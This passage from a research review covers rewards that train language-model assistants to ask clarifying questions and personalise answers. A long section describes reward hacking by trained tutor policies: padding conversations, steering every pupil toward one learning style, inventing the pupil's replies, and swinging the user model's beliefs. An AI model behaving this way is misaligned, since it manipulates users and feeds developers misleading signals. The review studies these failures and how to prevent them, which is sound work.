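where n is the number of missing facts the reply reveals, n_max is a cap and α is a weight. Q estimates where the question leads. It is the average, over several possible continuations, of the final answer's coverage score minus a charge for each turn. Coverage is an F1 score that falls when the answer omits something the user wanted or assumes something they didn't. If α is 0.1, a question that reveals two facts and leads to conversations worth 0.5 earns 0.7. A question that reveals only one fact but leads to conversations worth 0.7 earns 0.8. The term Q therefore gives credit to a question that makes later ones more productive.

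Zhang and colleagues calculate these rewards before training begins. A strong language model, GLM-5.1, is given the missing facts and proposes several questions at each point in a conversation. A simulated user answers them, revealing a fact only if the question asks for it. The method merges conversations that have revealed the same facts into a single state, so it doesn't explore the same continuation repeatedly. The policy, which is never given the missing facts, then learns to imitate the proposed questions, with greater weight on those that score above the others at the same point.

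Without training, the policy, Qwen3.5-27B, almost never asked questions. The first kind of vague request in the table omits only the goal, and the second also omits details. The numbers in brackets are coverage scores.

| Version | Goal hidden: asks | Goal and details hidden: asks | Complete request: asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% (0.49) | 2.0% (0.38) | 1.6% (0.58) |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% (0.52) | 47.2% (0.50) | 42.8% (0.59) |
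| Imitates the best-scoring conversations | 82.0% (0.60) | 85.6% (0.63) | 6.4% (0.71) |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% (0.64) | 91.2% (0.67) | 5.2% (0.74) |

The prompted model asked almost as often about complete requests as about vague ones, so prompting alone didn't teach it when to ask. Plain imitation produced most of the improvement, and comparing questions at the same point in the conversation added a few more percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used the rewards to choose which conversations to imitate, so the imitation also depended on the rewards.

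Removing Q lowered coverage from 0.64 to 0.58 on the first kind of vague request and from 0.67 to 0.60 on the second. Removing the count of facts lowered it less, to 0.60 and 0.66. At least in this dataset, looking ahead therefore improved coverage more than counting what a question reveals immediately.

The skill carried over only partly to other data. On ambiguous trivia questions from AmbigQA, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model trained the same way reached 34.4%. Both rates are far below the roughly 90% seen on VagueBench.

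A reward that counts facts also treats them as equally important, and the coverage score does much the same with its items. A developer would have to weight each fact by how much it affects the answer to bring this reward closer to the value of information.

### Rewards from the policy's own beliefs

All of these rewards depend on an external record or on the policy's actions. A reward can also use the policy's own beliefs, meaning the probabilities it gives to different answers. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) anticipated this idea when it rewarded each question according to how much the reply improved the accuracy of the agent's predictions about the hidden world.

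Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, measures b, the probability that the policy gives to the correct answer, before and after each exchange. The reward for the exchange is

λ max(ln b_after − ln b_before, 0)

This is differential log accuracy with γ = 1, except that it is cut off at zero and uses the policy itself in place of a separate user model. The name can mislead, because calculating b still requires a label with the correct answer.

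The cut-off removes the penalty for a fall in the probability of the right answer. If that probability drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and then returns to 0.5, the rewards add up to zero without the cut-off and to 0.693λ with it. Auzina and colleagues chose the cut-off because it made training more stable. They also penalize the policy for every turn and for repeated questions.

Two small Qwen3 models were trained to play 20 Questions and tested on 433 new words. The 4-billion-parameter model guessed 13.3% of the words after supervised fine-tuning, 24.4% after reinforcement learning with only a final reward, and 33.7% when the belief reward was added. The 1.7-billion-parameter model guessed 10.0%, 16.5% and 24.8%, respectively. DeepSeek-V3.2, more than a hundred times as large as either model, guessed 14.4% without special training.

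Auzina and colleagues also checked whether the policy's beliefs respond to evidence. In games played by a different model, the probability the policy assigned to the right word usually rose as the answers came in, and it rose faster in successful games. After training, the 4B model's questions raised this probability faster than before. The 1.7B model's questions did not, although its success rate also improved, perhaps because the reward encouraged something else, such as fewer repeated questions. Auzina and colleagues report that training also helped with customer service and personalisation, which it did not include.

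A policy's beliefs can also get worse as a conversation goes on. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure a belief's distance from the truth as −ln b(s*), where b(s*) is the probability the model assigns to the true state s*. They assume that a model makes larger errors in updating its belief when that belief is further from the truth. Under this and some technical assumptions, they prove that a conversation can enter a "belief trap", after which the expected distance stops shrinking however many questions the model asks.

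When training uses a final reward, belief traps can make a good early question look like a mistake. Suppose an assistant asks a useful question, goes astray two turns later and then wastes 20 turns. In Zou and colleagues' analysis, if its estimated prospects fall by more than about 0.1 per wasted turn, the total loss can outweigh the benefit of the question, and training then discourages asking it.

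Zou and colleagues propose T³, which ends a training conversation when it stops making progress. The true distance can't be observed, so T³ relies on signs such as repeated questions or a list of candidates that no longer shrinks. This rule needs no label, although the final reward still does. Across five puzzle-like tasks, they report gains of up to 30 percentage points and up to 34% less text generated during training.

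An accurate belief helps only if the model acts on it. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents list, before each action, the answers they still considered possible. The tasks were visual puzzles, such as finding an object under one of four cups. Sometimes an agent wrote that two cups were possible and then immediately guessed one. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several answers, untrained models committed to an answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task.

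Sin and colleagues' reward compares each action with what a well-informed player would do given the same evidence. In these puzzles, a program can calculate the exact probability of every answer because it has the rules that connect the hidden object to what the agent sees. With two cups left, the reward deducts about 7 points for guessing and almost nothing for lifting another cup. The deduction for guessing applies even if the guess is right, whereas a reward that checked only the final answer would reinforce a lucky guess.

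After training, the agents committed against their own notes on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. They did better because they kept looking for longer. Their answers were no more accurate than before at the same level of evidence, and each look provided about as much new evidence as before. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) also has the agent state its belief before it acts. It rewards the final outcome and also compares each step with others taken under the same belief.

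An assistant that recommends an exercise plan while its belief is split between two plans has a similar fault, and the question-based rewards don't directly correct it. But Sin and colleagues' solution is hard to transfer to conversation because the exact probabilities in the cups task follow from its rules, and no comparable rules specify how a student who loves stories answers a teacher.

### Mutual information without a conversation

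A reward can also use mutual information without having anything to do with asking questions. SAMI (self-supervised alignment with mutual information), a method from 2024, trains a model to follow written principles without preference labels. It increases

I(C;Y | X)

where C is a set of principles, Y is the model's response and X is the request. If one set of principles demands brevity and another demands detail, training makes each response more probable under the principles that produced it than under the other set. The principles then have a recognisable effect on what the model writes.

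A user's preferences could serve as the principles in SAMI. Training could then teach an assistant to act on a stated preference, which the teacher with the playdough failed to do. But SAMI puts the principles in the prompt, so the model already knows them and has no reason to ask. Its formula also doesn't include a user's reply, so finding out the preference requires a separate method.

### Learning from complete profiles instead

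A competing view is that reinforcement learning is the wrong tool for learning which questions to ask. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* that a reward at the end of a conversation discards most of what a developer knows about the users. If the training data contain complete preference profiles, a model can learn directly which preferences tend to occur together.

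Suppose two people ask what to do about a headache. A pregnant woman should avoid ibuprofen, while a marathon runner may want it. A request like this can involve 20 to 30 aspects of a response, from medical safety to tone, but each user cares about only two to four of them. The assistant can ask five questions to find out which ones.

Their method, Pep, first learns from complete profiles. It predicts a user's preference on each aspect c as

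v_c = β_c · z + noise

where z is a list of numbers that encodes the user's answers so far and β_c contains weights learned from the profiles. If people who dislike a conversational tone usually want precise definitions, the weights capture this, and an answer about tone changes the prediction about definitions. With a new user, Pep can choose the question expected to reduce its uncertainty about the other aspects the most. It updates its predictions after each answer, then passes a full predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response. The weights stay fixed, and there are only about 10,000 of them.

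Bose and colleagues compared Pep with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO. Both could ask five questions. The reinforcement learning reward measured how well the final response matched the simulated user's profile. In the table, a generic response scores 0% and a response based on the true profile scores 100%. The last column averages the four subjects.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
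|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| Pep | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

The third row is the strongest evidence against reinforcement learning. This baseline uses the average preferences for the task for every user and includes no questions, yet it scored higher than the trained policy in three of the four subjects. It also accounts for more than half of Pep's 12.3-percentage-point lead over reinforcement learning. Pep's questions and inferences add about five points to the baseline's score.

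Bose and colleagues attribute the reinforcement learning policy's weakness to fixed questions. They measured how often two users who gave different answers to the same question received different follow-up questions. With the policy, this never happened in mathematics and happened 21% to 28% of the time in the other subjects. With Pep, it happened 39% to 62% of the time. In one example about walking to work, the policy asked the same five questions of a user who wanted a casual answer and a user who wanted a formal one. Pep asked both about conversational tone, then asked the first about humour and the second about formal definitions.

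Asking fixed questions is a failure, but it doesn't explain the scores very well. The trained policy did best in mathematics, the only subject where it beat the average profile, even though it never adapted its questions there. A third system, CollabLLM, which was trained for general interactivity, varied its questions more than Pep did in two subjects but reached only 20% to 26% of the possible score. Pep gained little from choosing its questions carefully. After five questions, it closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the true one, compared with 21% when it picked questions at random. Most of its advantage comes from inferring preferences it never asked about.

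The choice of data also made fixed questions less useful. To focus on preferences specific to each task, Bose and colleagues removed aspects that appeared in 10% or more of the tasks. A standard list of questions would cover those common aspects best.

The theoretical argument concerns the number of possible question sequences. With 20 aspects and five questions, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16, or about 1.9 million, sequences, and a single score at the end doesn't show which question helped. By contrast, the number of complete profiles needed to learn the correlations doesn't depend on how many questions the assistant may ask. The number of sequences overstates the difficulty for a language model, which can apply what it learns from one sequence to similar ones, but assigning credit to individual questions is still a problem.

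This is also the problem that rewards at each turn are meant to solve, and the policy in this experiment had none. The results therefore count against training on a final score, which Kong, Auzina and their colleagues also found to be weaker. The results don't show how Pep would compare with a policy rewarded after every question. That comparison would need no extra labels, because the profiles Pep learns from would be enough to calculate a grounded reward after each question.

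Pep needs only five answers from a new user, but it has to learn from complete profiles of other people. Bose and colleagues used 50 simulated users for each of 100 problems per subject. They argue that collecting a real profile would take about as many questions as a few training conversations and would teach the model far more. This argument is persuasive when the relevant aspects are known in advance, as they are for Pep, which chooses from a prepared list and receives a value for each item. Bose and colleagues leave questions and answers in ordinary language to future work.

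## How can a model earn the reward without learning about the user?

A reward for learning about the user is calculated from a proxy for that learning, such as the output of a user model. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, and asking a good question is only one such behaviour. A policy is reward hacking when it obtains a high reward through behaviour that the reward was not meant to encourage.

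The best evidence comes from the education task, where Wan and colleagues trained six teachers, each with a different intrinsic reward. The table shows how often Gemini preferred each teacher to the baseline, which was trained only on the task reward.

| Intrinsic reward | Uses the true type? | Personalisation, all pupils | Story-lovers | Hands-on pupils | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
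| Accuracy | Yes | 92% | 92% | 92% | 13% |
| Differential accuracy | Yes | 57% | 63% | 51% | 28% |
| Differential log accuracy | Yes | 76% | 73% | 78% | 54% |
| Negative entropy | No | 50% | 0% | 100% | 27% |
| Differential entropy | No | 48% | 0% | 96% | 35% |
| Divergence | No | 7% | 4% | 10% | 1% |

The paper labels the results for each learning style only as "first" and "second" type. Its remark that the entropy-trained teachers insisted on hands-on lessons with story-lovers implies that they are the first type. This version of the paper gives differential accuracy as 57% for personalisation and 28% for quality, while another gives the 75.25% and 40.25% quoted earlier, so comparing rows of the table is safer than comparing across versions.

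### Talking for longer

The reward for the level of accuracy is the probability assigned to the true type minus the 0.5 that a blind guess between two learning styles would achieve. Once the belief in the true type reaches 0.9, the teacher receives 0.4 at every turn. The total over ten such turns is 4.0, while differential accuracy gives 0.4 in total (with γ = 1). At this task's weight of 9.0, each further turn adds 3.6 to the teacher's reward even if the pupil reveals nothing new and learns nothing about the topic.

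Wan and colleagues found that policies trained on the level of accuracy or entropy learned to prolong their conversations, and that quality suffered. In one published lesson on photosynthesis, the accuracy-trained teacher keeps the conversation going and repeats the word "story" throughout, but hardly teaches the topic. This lesson would still do well on personalisation, because the judge is told to compare only how well the teachers adapted to the pupil's preferred style. On its 92% personalisation score alone, this teacher would rank first of the six.

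Rewarding changes in accuracy instead of its level stops the model from earning reward for idle turns, but it did not fully restore lesson quality. When Gemini compared the two accuracy-based teachers, it chose the lessons of the one with the differential reward only 57% of the time, and both teachers lost heavily to the baseline. Part of the baseline's advantage came from training that closely matched the evaluation. The task reward was based on preferences collected with the same instructions that the judge later used to assess quality.

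Limiting the number of turns is a weaker remedy. These conversations already had a ten-turn limit, which caps the total at 4.0 but still gives the teacher a reason to use all ten. A per-turn penalty would have to exceed 3.6 to cancel the reward for an idle turn, and a penalty that large would also discourage turns in which the teacher teaches. With a differential reward, a small penalty is enough. Geishauser et al. and Auzina et al. both reward changes in a belief and penalize each turn.

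Kong and colleagues checked whether InfoPO, which rewards changes in the assistant's next action, led to longer conversations. In two of their three test suites, the number of turns rose early in training while each utterance became shorter. In the third, customer service, the untrained model rambled, and both the number of turns and the length of utterances fell from the start. When the researchers removed the adjustable weight, which reduces the information reward once some conversations succeed and others fail, conversations and utterances both grew longer. So the information reward encouraged longer conversations, and the task reward limited this effect.

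### Steering every pupil towards one type

A teacher can also make the user model confident in the wrong type. This is called controlling behaviour, and rewards based on entropy encourage it. Suppose the two learning styles are equally common. One teacher asks honest questions, after which the user model always assigns probability 0.9 to the pupil's true style. Another conducts every lesson so that the pupil looks like a hands-on learner, and the user model ends up assigning 0.99 to "hands-on" whatever the pupil's true style is.

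| Average reward | Honest questions | Steering everyone to "hands-on" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 0.368 | 0.637 |
| Rise in accuracy | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rise in log accuracy | 0.588 | −1.61 |

The entropy reward strongly favours steering. Under log accuracy, the steering teacher gains 0.683 on each hands-on pupil but loses 3.912 on each story-lover, an average of −1.61.

Steering earns more reward only if it produces more confidence than honest answers do. If a plain "I like stories" took the belief to 0.99, steering would earn nothing extra. The temperature of 5 that Wan and colleagues used in the education task may have prevented that. It divides the user model's raw scores by 5 before they are converted to probabilities, so odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of "stories" become a probability of only 0.88. A clear answer therefore leaves room for more reward, and a teacher can earn it by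 filling the rest of the lesson with cues that all suggest the same preference.

The results fit this account closely. Both entropy-trained teachers lost every comparison with the baseline on story-lovers and won nearly every one on hands-on pupils. Pooled over all pupils, they scored 50% and 48%, as if the reward had no effect. Differential entropy has the form required for potential-based shaping, but it failed in the same way as plain entropy, so that form does not protect against steering.

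In a published example, the pupil says outright that it prefers stories, but the teacher trained with differential entropy keeps guiding the lesson towards interactive activities. In the first turn, the teacher also writes a line of the pupil's dialogue. The researchers call this unexpected, though it is a very direct way to give the user model evidence.

The user model may therefore become confident in three ways. The simulated pupil may go along with whatever the teacher suggests, so its replies begin to sound like a hands-on learner's. The user model may respond to the teacher's words, since it reads the whole transcript. Or the teacher may invent the pupil's replies. Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern to steering in general, and their results don't show how much each of these contributed. Knowing this would help developers choose a fix, because they can block invented replies with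 a few lines of code, but making the pupil less agreeable is harder.

Entropy rewards either lesson style equally, so the push towards hands-on lessons may have come from the task reward. The instructions behind that reward describe a good lesson partly in terms of "active participation", which playdough satisfies more obviously than a story does. If this guess is right, an ungrounded reward will tend to push users towards whichever type the task reward already favours.

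From each run, the researchers shortlisted the checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) with the highest intrinsic reward, then reported the one with the best conversation quality. This may have made the failure look starker, because successful steering gives an entropy-trained teacher a high intrinsic reward. A developer who didn't know the pupils' true styles would probably choose checkpoints the same way, and would see only a rising reward.

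Grounding removes the incentive because steering can't raise average accuracy when the types are equally common. If the transcript ends up the same for both kinds of pupil, so does the belief, and the average probability given to the true style is

½ b(stories) + ½ b(hands-on) = ½

however confident the belief is. To do better, the teacher must let the pupil's type influence the conversation. Wan and colleagues checked for this by stopping lessons at the third turn. With the baseline, the transcript revealed the pupil's style about 70% of the time, mostly because pupils volunteered it. With differential accuracy it did so more than 90% of the time, because the teacher had learned to ask.

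Accuracy is easier to exploit when one type of user is more common. If seven in ten pupils prefer hands-on work and the user model starts at 0.5, a teacher can raise average accuracy by 0.2 by making the user model certain that every pupil is hands-on. That is half of what honest questions earn, and the teacher learns nothing. Log accuracy leaves much less to gain this way. A teacher that produces the same belief for everyone gains at most 0.082 nats, at a belief of 0.7, and loses 0.70 nats if it pushes the belief to 0.99. A developer with an uneven user population therefore has a reason to prefer log accuracy, despite its sensitivity to single confident mistakes.

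### Swinging the belief back and forth

The divergence reward produced the worst teacher of the six. Wan and colleagues report that this teacher learned to cause sharp shifts in the user model's belief from one turn to the next. The reward encourages such shifts in either direction.

Moving the belief in "stories" from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.368 nats. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.1 earns 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.758 nats, and so does moving it back. A teacher who establishes a preference in the first turn and reverses it in each of the next nine earns 16.2 nats, 44 times as much as one who learns the preference and continues the lesson. At a weight of 9.0, the task reward can have very little influence, as the quality score of 1% suggests. For the fitness task, the researchers weighted the divergence at only 0.1 and differential entropy at 5.0.

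Differential entropy gives no net reward for swings, since the gains and losses cancel, but the teacher can still steer. Geishauser and colleagues restricted their own divergence reward, for example by capping it at +1 per question and having a separate policy decide whether to ask. These restrictions limit the damage in another way. A smaller weight or a ceiling on each reward would limit what the model earns from a single swing, but the rewards would still accumulate over a long conversation.

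### A lesson that suits no pupil in particular

A teacher can also earn the task reward without learning about the user, as the baseline did with its "role-playing video" style. In the published lesson on photosynthesis, the pupil says it likes stories. The baseline teacher proposes a role-playing video with a narrated chapter for each stage, then a virtual-reality experience, quizzes and experiments, and finally a mock greenhouse. The pupil welcomes all of it. The teacher trained with differential log accuracy instead starts by asking how the pupil would like to explore the topic. When the pupil answers "stories", the teacher builds the lesson around a hero who fights a monster called the Chlorophyll Kraken.

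A reward that ignores the pupil's type favours the mixture. Suppose, using invented values, that a lesson in the right style is worth 1, a lesson in the wrong style 0.4, and a mixture 0.8 to everyone. If half the pupils prefer stories and half prefer hands-on activities, a reward model that scores each lesson by its average worth gives 0.7 to either style and 0.8 to the mixture. The mixture scores highest even when the teacher knows what the pupil likes. If the reward depended on the pupil, a teacher who asked first and chose the right style nine times in ten could expect 0.94, so asking would be better than giving everyone the mixture.

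The reward model in this task reads the transcript, so it could in principle detect that the pupil had asked for stories. However, the instructions for collecting its training preferences mention clarity, enthusiasm and participation, but not matching the lesson to the pupil.

This failure has a different cause from steering, since the baseline had no intrinsic reward to exploit. But the two can compound each other, because a task reward that doesn't depend on the user won't penalise a teacher for steering. In the education task, nothing counteracted the incentive to steer that the entropy rewards created.

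### Asking for everything at once

Even with a grounded reward, a policy can learn the wrong habit if the simulated user reveals too much. The simulator has the hidden profile in its prompt, and a vague request such as "tell me more" may make it recite the profile. The reward is then high and the belief is correct, but the policy has learned only that vague requests work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* gives this tendency as the reason for its "strict" simulator, which reveals task information only in answer to a specific and relevant question.

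*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) builds on that work and keeps the strict simulator. It trains one model to write both questions for the user and fact-checking queries for a separate verifier. A question earns reward for how much it raises the likelihood of the user's true goal, and a check for how much it raises the likelihood of a reference next action. The goal and the action are both labels, which suggests that newer designs still rely on known answers.

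Kong and colleagues looked for the same habit in InfoPO, whose reward doesn't check the user's goal. They compared targeted questions, which ask about a detail the task requires, with generic open ones. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic. The strength of this evidence depends on how common each kind was among all turns. The reward's correlation with reply length was only 0.157, so length accounts for about 2% of its variation, and targeted questions still did better among replies of similar length. Without the adjustable weight, generic questions became much more frequent.

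The policy also doesn't seem to depend on quirks of its training simulator. Replacing the GPT-4o-mini simulator with the stronger GPT-4.1 at test time left the average score on UserGym almost unchanged (0.552 to 0.558) and raised it on ColBench (0.480 to 0.502) and τ²-Bench (0.173 to 0.215). A policy that had learned only which phrases work on one simulator would probably have done worse with another, although two models from the same company may share some quirks.

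### The grounding dilemma

Using the true type stops the steering, but it requires a label that a developer may have hoped to do without and that nobody has for real users. A developer who wants to continue training on real conversations seems to have to choose between a reward that a policy can exploit and one that can't be calculated.

A cleverer formula might seem to offer a way out. If half of all pupils like stories, a user model that calls nearly everyone hands-on must be wrong, and a developer can notice this without knowing any individual pupil's style. A reward could build in the comparison by taking the entropy of the average belief over many pupils and subtracting the average entropy of the individual beliefs:

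H(average of b) − average of H(b)

Honest questions still earn 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The teacher who steers everyone towards hands-on work now earns 0.056 − 0.056 = 0.

But a teacher could steer half the pupils towards stories and half towards hands-on work regardless of what they like, perhaps using stories for history lessons and playdough for biology. The average belief is then 0.5, but each individual belief gives 0.99 to one type or the other, so the reward is back at 0.637. Every formula that uses only the beliefs has this weakness, because swapping the pupils' true types while keeping the beliefs the same would make correct beliefs false without changing the reward.

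Something outside the beliefs therefore has to connect them to the actual user, such as the user's type itself, a task result that depends on the type, or a user model that responds only to real evidence. Comparing the average belief with the known proportions is still a useful check, since it would have detected the problem with the entropy-trained teachers in the education task.

### Does a task reward that depends on the user help?

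The main evidence on this remedy comes from the fitness task, where the task reward already depends on the user. Wan and colleagues found that entropy rewards did no harm there. Plain entropy reached a success rate of 82% and differential entropy 84%, compared with 68.5% for the task reward alone. The accuracy-based rewards reached 84% to 87.5%. Differential entropy trailed the best accuracy-based reward by only seven of the 200 test conversations, a gap that could easily be chance.

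This result is encouraging for ungrounded rewards. A policy that made a user look like a hiker when they had a bad knee would recommend the wrong plan and lose its task reward. Training still requires a label, since someone must know the right plan for each training user. But the label is needed only once, at the end, and a developer can sometimes observe an outcome, such as whether the customer kept the laptop, without learning the customer's type.

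The two tasks differ in other ways, so the task reward may not be the full explanation. In the education task, the user model guesses the learning style directly from the transcript. In the fitness task, the published code has it answer five factual questions about the user, such as whether they have an injury, with "true", "false" or "unknown". Fixed rules then turn the answers into probabilities for the eight plans. Once the user has stated a fact, the user model treats it as certain, so honest questions can reduce entropy as much as possible, and steering can't reduce it further.

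The weight of the intrinsic reward also differed between the two tasks. In the lessons, it was nine times the weight of the task reward. In the fitness task, it was 1.7 times the weight of the task reward for differential entropy and a third of it for plain entropy, although the rewards are on different scales. Giving the reward model for lessons the pupil's learning style and training with entropy again, with everything else unchanged, would separate these explanations.

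### A user model that is harder to mislead

Freezing the user model, as is often suggested, is not enough to stop a policy from gaming the reward. In the education task, the user model was separate from the teacher, larger, and fixed throughout training, yet the entropy-trained teachers learned to steer it. Freezing prevents the policy from changing the model used to compute its reward, but it also keeps that model's errors constant, which gives the policy all of training to learn to exploit them.

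Letting the policy score its own beliefs instead also has risks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this so that the reward reflects what the policy itself has learned from the reply. It blocks the most direct form of cheating, because training doesn't directly adjust the policy to raise the score. But the policy uses the same parameters to ask questions and to score, so an update that changes its questions can also change the score. Li and colleagues avoid this with a frozen scorer. Their scorer also checks against a known answer, which the user model for lessons did not do when the reward was based on entropy.

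Changing what the user model reads could help more, although the experiments above did not test this or the remaining ideas here. If the user model read only the pupil's words, the teacher's own enthusiasm for playdough would no longer count as evidence. But leading questions would be harder to detect. If a pupil says "That sounds awesome" after the teacher proposes playdough, the reply is only weak evidence that the pupil likes it, and the user model couldn't discount the reply without the proposal as input.

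A better-founded option is to have the model estimate how likely each type of pupil would be to give this reply to this utterance. BED-LLM already predicts answers this way when it chooses questions. If story-lovers and hands-on pupils would both say "awesome" to playdough, the reply barely changes the belief about the pupil's type, so the teacher earns almost no reward for provoking it. This works only as well as the model predicts people's replies, and training would reward the teacher for finding the utterances where those predictions fail.

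A developer could also keep a second user model, from a different family, out of training. If the reward keeps rising but the second model's confidence doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting a weakness in the first model. If both rise, the policy may still be exploiting a weakness that the two models share, such as a tendency to treat a user's politeness as evidence of a preference.

### A few labels in the right places

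The dilemma is less severe if a few labels are enough, and the choice of which conversations to label matters a great deal. Checking the user model on ordinary conversations can give false reassurance. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training against a score f multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βf), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the untrained teacher steers a pupil in one lesson in 1,000, and the user model overrates those lessons enough that βf is 10 higher for them. Training multiplies their odds by about 22,000, so they become 96% of all lessons. A developer who checked 100 ordinary lessons before training would most likely have seen none of them.

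Dandapanthula and colleagues propose collecting expert labels where the optimisation is likely to go. Their method, envelope sampling, has four steps:

1. Train a trial model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw outputs from the trial model, with extra weight on the rarer ones.
3. Have experts label these outputs, and use the labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its instructions.
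4. Train the final model against the corrected judge.

A theorem gives the number of labels each approach needs in a simplified setting with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. With 100 bad outputs that together make up 1% of what the untrained model produces, and a required confidence of 95%, the theorem guarantees that about 1,500 labels from envelope sampling correct every error. Even 7,100 labels on ordinary outputs would leave some errors uncorrected, and strong optimisation would then exploit them. If the bad outputs made up only 0.1%, the 7,100 would rise to 71,000, while the 1,500 would stay the same.

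Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on writing clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In both, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with ordinary samples did not. They did not test the method on user models. To apply it there, a developer would train a trial teacher with an entropy reward, let it talk to a few hundred people whose learning styles are known, and use its failures to correct the user model before training the real teacher.

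The proof assumes that the judge is never too far from the truth, and the researchers concede that developers usually can't verify this. The user model for lessons may not meet this assumption, since under steering it was confidently wrong about an entire type of pupil. For real applications, Wan and colleagues suggest a cheaper source of labels: training the user model on what users do and finally choose, such as their clicks. But an assistant that has steered someone towards a product will also have influenced the click, making it a less reliable label.

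## What do these methods assume about users?

An assistant that never games its reward can still misjudge people who don't fit the method's assumptions about users. The belief b(u) describes a user who has one of the listed types before the conversation, keeps it throughout, can report it accurately, and doesn't mind answering questions. Simulated users usually meet these conditions because researchers write their profiles in advance, so training rarely shows what happens when a condition fails.

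### Everyone fits a type on the list

The belief gives any unlisted type a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise that, however strong the evidence. The teacher in the lesson example considers only two learning styles. Suppose a pupil who learns best from diagrams says, "I like books with lots of pictures." The user model might classify this as a love of stories and raise the probability of that style from 0.5 to 0.9. The teacher would still receive the usual 0.368 nats under the entropy reward. The accuracy reward would be undefined, because its formula requires the probability of the true type.

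Types can also be too coarse. Wan and colleagues call the two styles "lecture-based learning" and "hands-on activities" when describing their data, but their analysis refers to story-telling instead of lectures. A pupil who loves stories may find lectures dull. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their traits are simplified and that the method may personalise less well when users can't easily put their type into words.

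The fitness task avoids these problems because its eight plans cover every user, but a general request for help has no complete list of possibilities like this. One fix is to add a "something else" type with vague predictions. Suppose the teacher gives this type a 10% probability and each of the two known styles 45%. If pupils of either known style would make the remark about pictures 2% of the time, and everyone else 20% of the time, the remark raises the probability of "something else" to 53%, which gives the teacher a reason to ask an open question. If the predictions are too vague, though, the teacher will attribute every odd reply to this type.

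BED-LLM writes new descriptions of possible users at each turn instead of using a fixed list. This suits an assistant that only has to choose questions. To train with a grounded reward, a developer would also need a way to judge whether a description matches the real user.

### A preference exists before anyone asks about it

The belief update assumes that a user's preference exists whether or not anyone asks about it. But *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of evidence that people often construct a preference while answering the question.

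In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers chose between them, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Even among the gamblers who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

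Economists who suspected a flaw repeated the experiments with real incentives and stricter controls, but the preference reversals persisted. Slovic attributes much of the effect to the form of the answer, because asking people for a price draws their attention to the amounts of money. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things such as a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

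Two assistants could therefore become confident of opposite beliefs about the same person if one asked "Which would you rather have?" and the other asked "What is each one worth to you?" Information gain doesn't prevent this, because it favours questions that people can answer firmly, and the gamblers answered both firmly. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the answers.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from this research that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. They also review evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Such preferences are also hard for an assistant to infer, so it may keep asking these people questions and influence them more.

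The best defence of assuming stable preferences is that many of the things an assistant needs to know are facts or settled habits. A user with a bad knee has one however the question is worded. Experience can also make preferences more consistent. In two studies, preference reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but someone asking a chatbot for a single recommendation gets little of this.

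Another approach is to accept that the conversation shapes the preference and try to shape it well. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through a reflective dialogue about their values. It cites consumer research in which people who reflected on trade-offs stated more stable preferences. But even a stable preference might have been different if the prompts had been different.

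### Some preferences can stay open

An assistant may not need a settled preference in order to act. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, study requests that leave something undetermined, such as a group looking for an apartment that hasn't made one of the necessary comparisons. The researchers consider every complete ranking p that fits what the group has said. If Γ(p) is the set of acceptable apartments under ranking p, the apartments that are acceptable under all of them are

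R = ∩ Γ(p)

If R contains an apartment, the assistant should choose it without asking. If each ranking has an acceptable apartment but R is empty, the assistant should ask about the comparison that would determine which apartment to choose. If no apartment meets the group's limits on budget and commuting, more questions about taste can't help, so the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to those limits.

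A reward for information gain has no such stopping rule, because an answer can earn the reward without affecting the choice. The rule based on R also needs no probabilities, so it still works if the group has never thought about the comparison and has no ranking to reveal.

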